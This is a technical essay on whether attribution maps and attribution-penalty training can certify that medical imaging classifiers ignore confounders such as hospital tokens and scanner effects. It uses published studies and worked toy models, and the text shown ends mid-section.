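# Whether attribution-based checks can certify that a medical imaging classifier ignores confounders

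## Confounders, attribution maps and what it means to ignore a region

A medical imaging classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as a chest radiograph, and returns a probability that the patient has a particular disease. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks. A training procedure adjusts their millions of internal parameters until the outputs match the diagnoses attached to a large set of past images. Training therefore favors any feature that predicts the diagnosis, whether or not it has anything to do with the disease. Attribution maps, which score each pixel or region for its contribution to a single prediction, are one way to look for reliance on unrelated features. Some developers use the maps during training, penalizing scores on parts of the image that an expert has marked as irrelevant, and one proposed safeguard is to inspect the maps before a device goes on sale.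 Whether such an inspection could certify that a classifier ignores part of an image depends on what "ignore" means.

### A pneumonia classifier and a metal token

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together and measured its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on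 new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

A good part of the network's AUC of 0.931 came from telling two hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 without using the images, by ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from. When they scored the network within one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

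The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital from the radiograph, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Attribution maps for that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, often in a form specific to the site. In a blog post on the same work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, one of the researchers showed maps for the disease predictions. Several put positive weight on such markers and on the printed word PORTABLE, and one put a large negative weight on the patch of lung that looked infected. These results do not quite prove that the pneumonia network depended on the token. The weight a map gives a marker does not measure the marker's effect on the prediction, and the researchers did not erase the token and run the network again to measure it.

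### What a confounder is, and why training picks it up

In work on medical classifiers, a confounder is an image feature, such as the token in the corner, that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The causal literature uses the word more narrowly, for a common cause of two variables, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains. Under that definition, the confounder is the hospital, because it affects both the token and the chance of a pneumonia label. The wider usage suits images better because the classifier receives only the hospital's visible effect on the image, which is the token.

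A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a confounder and fails where the confounder's link to the diagnosis changes. A model's reliance on a confounder is how much its output changes when only the confounder changes. A network may carry information about a confounder without using it for the diagnosis. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction from earlier shortcut tests. The near-perfect hospital recogniser therefore shows that information about the hospital is available, but not how much a pneumonia classifier uses it.

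A classifier can learn to rely on a confounder because ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images, and the labels record the diagnosis but not the evidence for it. The *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives the example of scanners from two manufacturers that produce images of different average brightness. If the manufacturer correlates with the diagnosis, a network can classify the training set perfectly by brightness, which is far easier to learn than the signs of disease. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the confounder may also be the better predictor in the data at hand, because the true signs are noisier. A network with enough spare parameters can then memorise the few images that break the pattern.

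Zech and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism by changing only the disease rates at each hospital. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who saw only the scores from the first two hospitals would have preferred the network that did worse in Indiana.

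Some of these links are accidents of how researchers assembled the data, as with the pooled hospitals. Others come from clinical practice itself. Clinicians everywhere order portable radiographs for patients too ill to leave their beds, so a portable scanner predicts disease in new hospitals too. This makes the confounder harder to catch, because the classifier's performance may not drop at a new hospital.

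### Where in the image a confounder sits

Researchers have sorted confounders by origin. *Source Matters* (2024), for instance, separates patient-level confounders, such as sex, from environment-level ones, which it divides into external objects, such as a tag, and imaging effects, such as denoising. For attribution maps, the relevant property is location. An expert's mask divides the image into a forbidden region, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a permitted region, which is the rest. Checks based on these maps assume that the confounder is in the forbidden region.

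Localised confounders come closest to satisfying this condition, because an expert can draw an outline around a token, a printed label or a chest drain. In an experiment on small photographs, *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) used about the simplest case possible, a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. Chest drains are harder to mask because they run into the chest, so a mask that forbids everything outside the lungs leaves part of the drain in the permitted region.

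Contextual confounders, such as the patient's position or the view direction, don't occupy a distinct region of the image. Patients who can walk stand for a chest radiograph, while those in intensive care lie on their backs, and posture changes how the heart and lungs appear. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 radiographs, lists posture as a likely confounder in its data, along with the learnable signature of a particular X-ray machine. The researchers had cropped the images to the lungs, which amounts to deleting the forbidden region, but their networks still learned to tell the data sources apart.

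Some confounders are spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's gain, blur and noise texture, or the compression that a hospital's archive applies. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes them as a distinctive style that scanners and protocols give to a hospital's images. A human reader may not see them. The model that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals responded strongly to the metal token, but the token wasn't necessary for identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided each image into 49 subregions, an average of 35.7 were each enough on their own to identify an NIH radiograph with at least 95% certainty. A mask offers very little protection against such a confounder, since a network could keep all its attribution inside the lungs and still identify the scanner from that region.

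### Five ways to produce a map

Input gradients are the oldest of the methods in wide use. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, $\partial S_c/\partial I$, and used its absolute value as the map. This takes one backward pass through the network. The map shows which pixels would move the score most if they changed by a tiny amount. It can miss an important feature because the score may already have levelled off. For example, the function $1-\max(0,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards, so at $x=2$ the gradient is zero even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

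Integrated Gradients is a repair for this defect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, move in a straight line to the real image $x$, and add up the gradients on the way:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. But because of the factor in front, any pixel that equals the baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, a black border around the image can therefore never show up in the map, however much the network depends on it.

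Grad-CAM works on the network's internal feature maps instead of on pixels. The method, described by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) in *Grad-CAM*, weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and one cell can easily straddle the edge of a mask. Setting negative values to zero also removes evidence against the disease. The blog post on the pneumonia work includes a patient whose marker, from an ordinary scanner, lowered the predicted chance of an enlarged heart. A Grad-CAM map for the disease does not show that kind of influence.

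LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) treats the classifier as a black box. It divides the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and greys out random subsets of them to make altered copies. It runs the classifier on each copy, then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients form the attribution map. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges a limitation that matters for spread-out confounders. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label.

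SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define a feature's score as the average change in the expected output when that feature is added to those already included, taken over all possible orders of adding features. They proved that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only this one satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The features not yet added are a problem because a network needs a complete image. The usual approximation fills them in with values from other images as though the regions varied independently, so the network receives composites of one patient's lungs and the corner of another patient's image.

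A map from any of these methods can look right to a radiologist and still misrepresent the network. A map is plausible if it agrees with the region a human expert would point to, and faithful (or has fidelity) if it agrees with what actually drives the output. Sundararajan and colleagues considered grading maps by the share of attribution inside a human-drawn box. But in their photograph of a butterfly, the leaf under the insect may have contributed to the prediction, and a method that correctly highlighted the leaf would score lower. More generally, they could find no empirical test that separated errors made by the network from errors made by the attribution method. When someone inspects maps for confounders, an implausible map exposes a shortcut if it is faithful, but a plausible map is reassuring only if it is faithful too, and inspecting the map does not establish that.

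### Three meanings of "ignores the confounder"

Suppose a manufacturer states that its classifier ignores the hospital token. The statement could mean any of the following.

- (a) Little attribution falls in the forbidden region. With a score $\phi_i$ for each pixel and a forbidden region $R$, one can measure this as the share $\sum_{i\in R}|\phi_i| \,/\, \sum_i|\phi_i|$.
- (b) The output stays the same when the confounder alone changes. The direct check is a paired marker test, which compares the outputs for the same image with and without the token.
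- (c) Performance stays the same when the confounder's link to the diagnosis is broken. The severe version is a reversed-correlation test, with a test set in which the link runs the opposite way from training.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, define the problem using a confounding label, such as the patient's sex, that is positively correlated with the disease in the training data and negatively correlated with it in the test data. A classifier that relies mainly on the confounder will have an AUC below 0.5 on the test data.

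Claim (a) is about a map, and the other two are about the classifier. An example from Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrates the difference. A model multiplies its two inputs, $f=x_1x_2$, and is evaluated at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 0.5 to each input. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Now suppose $x_1$ is the presence of the token and $x_2$ is a finding in the lung. The second baseline already contains the token, so the token's attribution is correctly computed as zero and claim (a) holds. But removing the token reduces the output from 1 to 0, so claim (b) fails. Sarpong and Commey explain that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that few users state.

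Either of claims (b) and (c) can also hold without the other, though the difference is less dramatic. A token might shift every predicted probability by two percentage points and leave the ranking of patients almost unchanged. Performance then holds up when the link between hospital and disease is broken, even though the token still changes individual outputs. Conversely, a classifier may ignore the token entirely but identify the hospital from its scanner noise. It passes the paired marker test for the token but fails once the hospital stops predicting the disease.

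Patients need (b) and (c). Zech and colleagues describe the danger with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. Many of the positive images in the NIH data therefore contain a tube, and a classifier that has learned to look for tubes could miss an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department, even if its attribution map was clean. An attribution check, however, measures (a), so the case for certification by attribution map depends on a further argument from (a) to (b) or (c).

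### Held-out checks, and what a certificate adds

Developers often reply that they checked the maps on held-out material, meaning material not used in training, but this can refer to three quite different checks.

Checking held-out images means applying the same attribution method to images from new patients and looking for the same confounder. This guards against a network that has memorised its training set, but not against a confounder that the training and held-out sets share. When researchers split one collection at random, the two sets share all their confounders. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by relying on the header word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

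A held-out attribution method is one that the training penalty did not use, for example LIME on a network whose training penalised input gradients. A network might satisfy the penalty without changing its behaviour, and another method could reveal this. Attribution methods differ enough for this check to provide some information. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This low agreement also makes the check's results hard to interpret, because a disagreement may come only from differences between the methods.

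A held-out confounder is one that no mask covered during training. For example, the developer penalises attribution to the token, and the inspector then checks whether the classifier relies on drains or posture. Of the three checks, this one is closest to what hospitals worry about, because they rarely know their confounders in advance.

Even a good check of this sort shows only that someone looked at some maps and saw nothing wrong. A certificate also states a claim, an error rate and a scope. The claim has to be (a), (b) or (c), for a named confounder. The error rate is partly simple arithmetic. If an inspector draws 300 images at random and none of the maps highlights the token, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of such maps would do so. This bounds only the failures of claim (a), not how often the token changes the output while the map looks clean.

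Achara and colleagues come closer than most to providing a proper error rate. Their audit uses a statistical test over a whole dataset instead of inspection of single images. They compare the audited network with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. For each network, they rank the image regions by average attribution, then test whether the audited network's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's more than expected by chance. The p-values limit false alarms, but they do not bound the error a regulator would care about more, which is passing a network that relies on the attribute. The researchers describe the evidence as correlational.

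Scope is the part developers most easily overlook. It has to include the attribution method and its reference, as the example of the product shows, and also the patients and the equipment. These can differ even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable radiographs from the inpatient wards from those from the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had bought their scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

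## How training penalises attributions to forbidden regions

An attribution penalty makes claim (a), that little attribution falls in the forbidden region, part of the training objective. To the classification loss that ordinary training minimises, it adds a second loss that grows with the attribution in that region. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, give the general form:

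$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\text{expl}_X\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $X$ for the images, $y$ for the recorded diagnoses, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ for the attribution maps, and $\text{expl}_X$ for the expert's annotation, usually a mask. The developer chooses $\lambda$ according to how much extra classification loss they will accept for a cleaner map, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. Only training uses the annotation, so the finished device still receives the whole image, including the hospital token.

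### One training step

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a penalty of this kind that uses input gradients as the attribution map. For a chest radiograph with a token in the corner, and a mask $M$ that equals 1 on the forbidden pixels and 0 elsewhere, one training step goes as follows.

1. The network computes a probability for each class, and the classification loss compares these with the recorded diagnosis.
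2. A backward pass from the output to the pixels computes the input gradient, which serves as the attribution map.
3. The program multiplies the map by $M$, so that only the forbidden part remains.
4. It squares the remaining values, adds them up, multiplies the sum by $\lambda$ and adds the result to the classification loss.
5. It works out how this total changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

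The last step is the expensive one. The map is already a derivative, so the update needs the derivative of a derivative. For one forbidden pixel $x_d$ and one output score $s$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2=2\lambda\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_d}\,\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_d}$$

On the right-hand side, the first factor after $2\lambda$ is the score's current response to the pixel, and the second is how fast that response changes with the parameter. If the response at a training image is zero, the penalty doesn't affect the update, regardless of what the network would do with a different token in the same place.

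Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, estimate that even the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory needed for a given batch of images. When they applied Ross and colleagues' penalty to photographs of skin lesions, they had to cut the batch to 16 images and use a very small learning rate, because larger rates made the loss numerically undefined. The penalty was easier to use on small images of handwritten digits, where a pass through the training data took 11.2 seconds instead of 4.7.

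### What the main versions penalise

The published penalties differ mainly in the map they use, and hence in what they leave unconstrained. Ross and colleagues penalise

$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $n$, and $M_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of that image is forbidden. The term acts on each forbidden pixel separately and puts no condition on the permitted region. They considered requiring large gradients in the permitted region instead, but a relevant pixel should often have a small gradient when the case is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient ought to be.

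In a diagnostic model with two classes, summing over the classes makes the penalty almost zero for patients about whom the model is undecided, even though these are the patients whose diagnosis a token could most easily change. If $p$ is the predicted probability of disease, the derivative of $\log p+\log(1-p)$ equals $(1-2p)$ times the derivative of the log-odds. The penalty is therefore zero at $p=0.5$, however strongly the log-odds respond to the token.

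GradMask does not have this gap. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, designed it for scans in which an expert has outlined a lesion, and it forbids everything outside the outline. One variant penalises the gradient of the score for disease. The other, which they call contrast, penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores:

$$\Big\lVert\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\cdot(1-x_{\text{seg}})\Big\rVert_2$$

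Here $x_{\text{seg}}$ is 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside. A pixel that raises both scores equally does not affect the diagnosis, so the contrast variant does not penalise it.

The Grad-CAM version moves the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) proposed it, and Friedrich and colleagues write the loss as the sum of $\big(M_n\,\text{norm}(\text{GradCAM}_\theta(X_n))\big)^2$ over the images, where "norm" rescales the map. In their timings on digit images, training took 291 seconds with this penalty, 492 with the input-gradient penalty and 96 with no penalty. But the penalty shares Grad-CAM's limitations, so it is imprecise at the edge of the mask and does not penalise a token that lowers the predicted chance of disease. Because of the rescaling, a network can also reduce the penalty by increasing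 attribution to the lungs without changing its response to the token.

Rieger and colleagues avoid the second derivative. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), splits the class scores into $g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x)$, where $\beta(x)$ is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and $\gamma(x)$ is everything else. CDEP carries both parts forward through the network layer by layer, so the update needs only an ordinary backward pass. The penalty is the absolute difference between $\beta$, converted to a probability scale, and a target that the user supplies. For a confounder, the target is zero contribution.

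CDEP constrains a group of pixels as a whole instead of each pixel separately. It can also target confounders that have no fixed location. In a digit task where colour revealed the class, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) objects that each type of layer needs its own decomposition rule. Some architectures may have no such rule. The claimed savings are largest when the developer freezes the early layers and retrains only the last few, but when Rieger and colleagues trained a whole network on digits, CDEP used more memory than the gradient penalty (0.068 against 0.046 gigabytes) and took longer.

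A version called Right for the Better Reasons multiplies the input gradient by an influence function before squaring. In Friedrich and colleagues' simplified form, the influence function measures how a small change to a pixel of a training image would change the direction of that image's parameter update. The penalty therefore applies to forbidden pixels that affect both the prediction and the learning. Because the influence function contains a second derivative, computing the update requires a third. Training took 10 to 13 times as long as without a penalty, and Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the loss to keep it from diverging.

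Other objectives reward attribution inside the permitted region. The loss in Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) is the mean squared difference between the rescaled Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant pixels. Friedrich and colleagues describe HINT as a reward that does not explicitly train the network to avoid a confounder, although their formula, read literally, also penalises attribution outside the mask. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compare several objectives in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. A per-pixel cross-entropy loss only encourages attribution inside the mask, so a network can satisfy it and still rely on the token. An $L_1$ loss suppresses attribution outside the mask but also pushes it to be uniform inside, including over any background within the expert's box. The Energy loss, which they propose, maximises the share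 of positive attribution that falls inside the box without constraining how it is distributed there. Of these objectives, it comes closest to optimising claim (a) as a regulator might measure it.

### A model with two features

A model small enough to solve by hand shows what the penalty does when everything works. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ if a radiograph shows a lung finding and $-1$ if it does not. Let $x_2$ be $+1$ for the token of a hospital with many pneumonia patients and $-1$ for the token of a hospital with few. Half the patients have pneumonia. In the training data the finding matches the diagnosis in 80% of patients and the token in 90%, and the two err independently. The model is logistic:

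$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

Without a penalty, training arrives at $w_1=\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ and $w_2=\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. Whenever finding and token disagree, the token wins.

Now forbid $x_2$. The gradient of the log-odds is $(w_1,w_2)$ for every patient, so penalising the square of its forbidden part adds $\lambda w_2^2$ to the average classification loss. Setting the derivatives of the total to zero and writing $t=\lambda w_2$ gives

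$$w_2=\tfrac12\ln\frac{(0.72-t)(0.18-t)}{(0.02+t)(0.08+t)}$$

The four constants are the shares of patients for whom both features match the diagnosis (0.72), only the token matches (0.18), neither matches (0.02) and only the finding matches (0.08). Solving for several values of $\lambda$ gives the weights below. The last two columns show the predicted probability of pneumonia with each token for one patient who has the finding.

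| $\lambda$ | Weight on finding | Weight on token | Probability, token $+1$ | Probability, token $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 97% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.73 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 87% | 60% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 81% | 77% |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.013 | 80% | 80% |

The weight on the token shrinks towards zero, roughly as $0.128/\lambda$ once $\lambda$ is large, but never reaches it. An unsquared penalty, such as the norm in GradMask, would add $\lambda|w_2|$ instead and make the weight exactly zero for $\lambda \ge 0.256$.

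In this model, the penalty removes reliance on the token because the weight $w_2$ determines both the gradient and the reliance. Switching the token changes the log-odds by exactly $2w_2$ for every patient, so a small gradient at any one point means a small effect for all patients. In a deep network, the penalty isn't guaranteed to remove reliance, because the gradient varies from point to point and the penalty controls it only at the training images.

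The table also shows that claim (c) can hold when claim (b) fails. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.044, the finding outweighs the token, and the model's accuracy is 80% whether the token agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of patients or in 10%. Claim (c) therefore holds at $\lambda=0.1$, as measured by accuracy. But switching the token at this $\lambda$ still changes this patient's probability by 27 percentage points, so claim (b) fails.

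### Changing the image instead of the map

A developer who has a mask can use it to alter the training images without computing an attribution map. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) separates methods that add a loss from those that update the data. The best-known example of the second kind is the counterexample: a copy of a training image with the same diagnosis but different content in the forbidden region. Friedrich and colleagues list three ways to fill that region: random values, a fixed alternative, or the content of the same region in another image of the same class. The last is a poor choice against a hospital token because images of the same class tend to carry the same token.

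Counterexamples act on the classifier's predictions by showing the same lungs with different corners and one diagnosis, so relying on the corner lowers accuracy. The method works with any kind of classifier, and in Friedrich and colleagues' timings it took less time than every penalty because it only doubled the data. But the original images stay in the training set, so adding one copy of each only weakens the confounder's link to the diagnosis. In the two-feature model, adding one copy per patient with a random token lowers the token's agreement with the diagnosis from 90% to 70%, and its weight from 2.20 to 0.85. Nine copies per patient lower the weight to 0.16. To reach zero, the developer has to randomise the token in every image.

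In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ran a control experiment in which they shuffled all the pixels outside the mask during training and tested the network on intact images. They reshuffled the pixels each time an image came up so that the altered region would not contain a consistent pattern. Blacking the region out is riskier because if only healthy patients have a marker and the developer paints it black, the black patch becomes the new marker.

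They also proposed a hybrid called activation difference. It runs the intact image and the shuffled copy through the network and penalises the distance between their internal activations at a chosen layer. If the distance is zero, everything computed from that layer, including the diagnosis, is the same for both images. The penalty therefore targets claim (b), at least for the kind of replacement used in training. Unlike a low input gradient, a low activation difference is direct evidence about the output.

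Ross and colleagues preferred the map for two reasons. First, altering images requires someone to decide what a realistic alteration looks like, which differs between types of data. Second, deleting a region assumes that the mask is exactly right. If an expert's outline misses the edge of a tumour, a soft penalty still lets the network use that edge to some extent, while deletion removes it entirely.

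### Who draws the masks, and how many

Radiologists' time is expensive, so developers look for cheaper ways to get masks. GradMask reuses lesion outlines from public segmentation datasets. These outlines exist only for patients who have a lesion, so they don't show which regions to forbid in a healthy scan. Rao and colleagues use bounding boxes, which take far less work to draw than object outlines.

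A short program can draw the mask for a confounder with a distinctive look. Benign images in a large public collection of skin photographs often show a coloured patch beside the lesion. Rieger and colleagues divided each photograph into segments of similar colour and marked those that differed strongly in colour from typical light skin. Nobody has to annotate the images by hand, but the rule would need a new reference colour for patients with darker skin.

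When a confounder has no clear outline, researchers have to guess where the mask should go. Viviano and colleagues combined chest radiographs from two hospitals and knew that the images differed far from the lungs, so they forbade everything outside a central circle. The procedure doesn't check whether the confounder also appears inside the circle. A mask also covers only the confounders that somebody noticed. In the skin photographs, rulers appeared beside about 13% of cancerous lesions and 5% of benign ones, by a rough count. No mask covered the rulers, and Rieger and colleagues found that their penalised network used them just as the ordinary one did.

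The number of masks is less of an obstacle. In Ross and colleagues' loss, an image without a mask adds nothing to the penalty. On a toy task with two equally good rules, they needed about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the data, to make the network switch from one rule to the other. When every batch contained annotated images, 50 were enough. Rao and colleagues report that boxes on 1% of the training images gave useful guidance. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks were enough for the input-gradient penalty on digits, while training with counterexamples required considerably more. These are easy cases, however, because the confounder looks much the same in every image. A hospital with a dozen styles of token would presumably need examples of each.

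Ross and colleagues also describe a procedure for developers who have no masks. The developers train a network, forbid the pixels where its input gradients were largest, train again, and repeat. This produces a series of networks that use different evidence, and an expert picks the most sensible one. The expert does not have to draw masks, but the choice depends entirely on their impression of the attribution maps.

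### Choosing $\lambda$

Developers usually set a training constant, such as the strength of a penalty, by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation images. That fails here if the validation images come from the same hospitals as the training images. In the two-feature model, validation accuracy is 90% with no penalty and drops to 80% once the penalty is strong enough to have an effect, so this method would select a value too weak to help. Simpson and colleagues tuned GradMask by validation AUC. That is reasonable for their stated aim of reducing overfitting on small datasets, but it would not favour values that make the classifier ignore a confounder also present in the validation images.

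Ross and colleagues recommend ignoring validation accuracy and raising $\lambda$ until the classification loss and the penalty are about the same size at the start of training. In their experiments, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger $\lambda$ the penalty outweighed the classification loss and the network did no better than guessing. The rule can be applied without confounder-free data, but it is only a rule of thumb and doesn't measure how much the network still relies on the confounder.

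A developer can tune directly for the right outcome on data that reverse the confounder's link to the disease. Viviano and colleagues did this with a training set in which 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital and a validation set in which only 10% did. A manufacturer can do the same only if it already knows the confounder, has recorded it for each image, and can find enough patients who break the pattern. Friedrich and colleagues picked the $\lambda$ with the best test performance, so the accuracies they report for those tests are somewhat optimistic. The size of $\lambda$ also means little by itself. On the same digit images, they used 1 for the Grad-CAM penalty, 10 for input gradients and 1,000,000 for CDEP.

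A developer may also choose $\lambda$ by looking at the maps. Rao and colleagues scored every saved version of their networks on validation images, both for classification and for how well the attribution stayed inside the boxes, and kept those that no other version beat on all scores. This is a sensible way to study the trade-off between accuracy and localisation. But if a manufacturer selects a network this way and then submits its clean maps as evidence, the maps show the regulator only the property that the network was selected for.

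If a developer trains 20 networks, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing a map inspection on the validation images by accident, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. Fresh images would expose most such accidents, but not a network that satisfies the penalty's own attribution method and still relies on the token. Selecting for clean maps is as likely to pick that network as one that ignores the token. Friedrich and colleagues found that penalised networks tend to look cleanest under the attribution method used in the penalty. A developer who wants the maps to count as evidence would therefore have to fix the rule for choosing $\lambda$ beforehand and keep back an attribution method not used in training or selection.

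## What a low attribution does and does not imply

A network can satisfy an attribution penalty and still rely on the hospital token. Models with only one, two or three inputs are enough to show how this happens. They also show the opposite error, in which cleaning up the attribution map makes a sound model worse.

### A marker with a flat gradient

Let $m$ be the opacity of a marker in the corner of a radiograph, 0 if the marker is absent and 1 if it is fully visible. With the rest of the image fixed, suppose the model's logit (the log-odds of disease) is

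$$g(m)=-2+4(3m^2-2m^3)$$

Adding the marker raises the logit from $-2$ to 2 and the probability of disease from 0.12 to 0.88. But the slope of the curve is $24m(1-m)$, which is zero at both $m=0$ and $m=1$. The input gradient at the marker is therefore zero on both images, so a penalty on input gradients adds nothing to the training loss for either. The slope reaches 6 halfway between them, but no patient's radiograph contains a half-transparent marker, so training never penalizes that slope and the inspector never sees it.

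The formula is artificial, but any marker detector whose response levels off once the marker is clearly present behaves in much the same way. In the earlier two-feature example, the logistic model could lower its gradient only by reducing its weight on the token. A sufficiently flexible network trained on the same data can keep the predictions that minimise the classification loss and make its output flat around the two token values that occur in the data. Its penalty is then zero and its classification loss is as low as it would be without the penalty, so no model that stops using the token can have a lower total loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$. This argument concerns only the minimum of the loss. Training may more easily reach a model whose response to the token is small everywhere, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

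Integrated Gradients does pick up the marker, but only on some images, and which ones depends on whether the baseline contains the marker.

| Image | Probability of disease | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline without marker | Integrated Gradients, baseline with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Marker | 0.88 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With the marker-free baseline, the image without a marker gets an attribution of zero, even though the model uses the marker's absence, which keeps this patient's probability at 0.12. Similarly, for the untreated patient with a collapsed lung, the missing chest tube lowers the predicted probability, but a map with a tube-free baseline doesn't show this effect.

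SHAP compares the image with a sample of other patients' images, so its result depends on how common the marker is in that sample. If half of the sample images have the marker, its attribution is 2 for a marked image and $-2$ for an unmarked one. If 5% have it, the attributions are 3.8 and $-0.2$, and an inspector could easily overlook the $-0.2$.

### A scanner that shows through the lungs

A better attribution method can find a marker that the input gradient misses, but it can't help when the forbidden region has low attribution because the model doesn't use that region.

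Suppose a scanner multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a constant, its gain. Scanner A has a gain of 1 and scanner B a gain of 1.2, so lungs with an average brightness of 0.50 on scanner A have an average brightness of 0.60 on scanner B. Let the model's logit be $40(b-0.55)$, where $b$ is the average brightness of the lung pixels. The same patient gets a logit of $-2$ on scanner A and 2 on scanner B, so the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, as before. If average lung brightness varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.02 at a gain of 1, the model's threshold of $b=0.55$ identifies the scanner correctly about 99% of the time.

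The formula uses no pixels outside the lungs, so the input gradient there is zero on every image, and so is the Integrated Gradients attribution from every baseline. Shuffling or blacking out those pixels also leaves the output unchanged. The map shows attribution spread over the lungs, which is what a radiologist would hope to see from a model that measures lung opacity.

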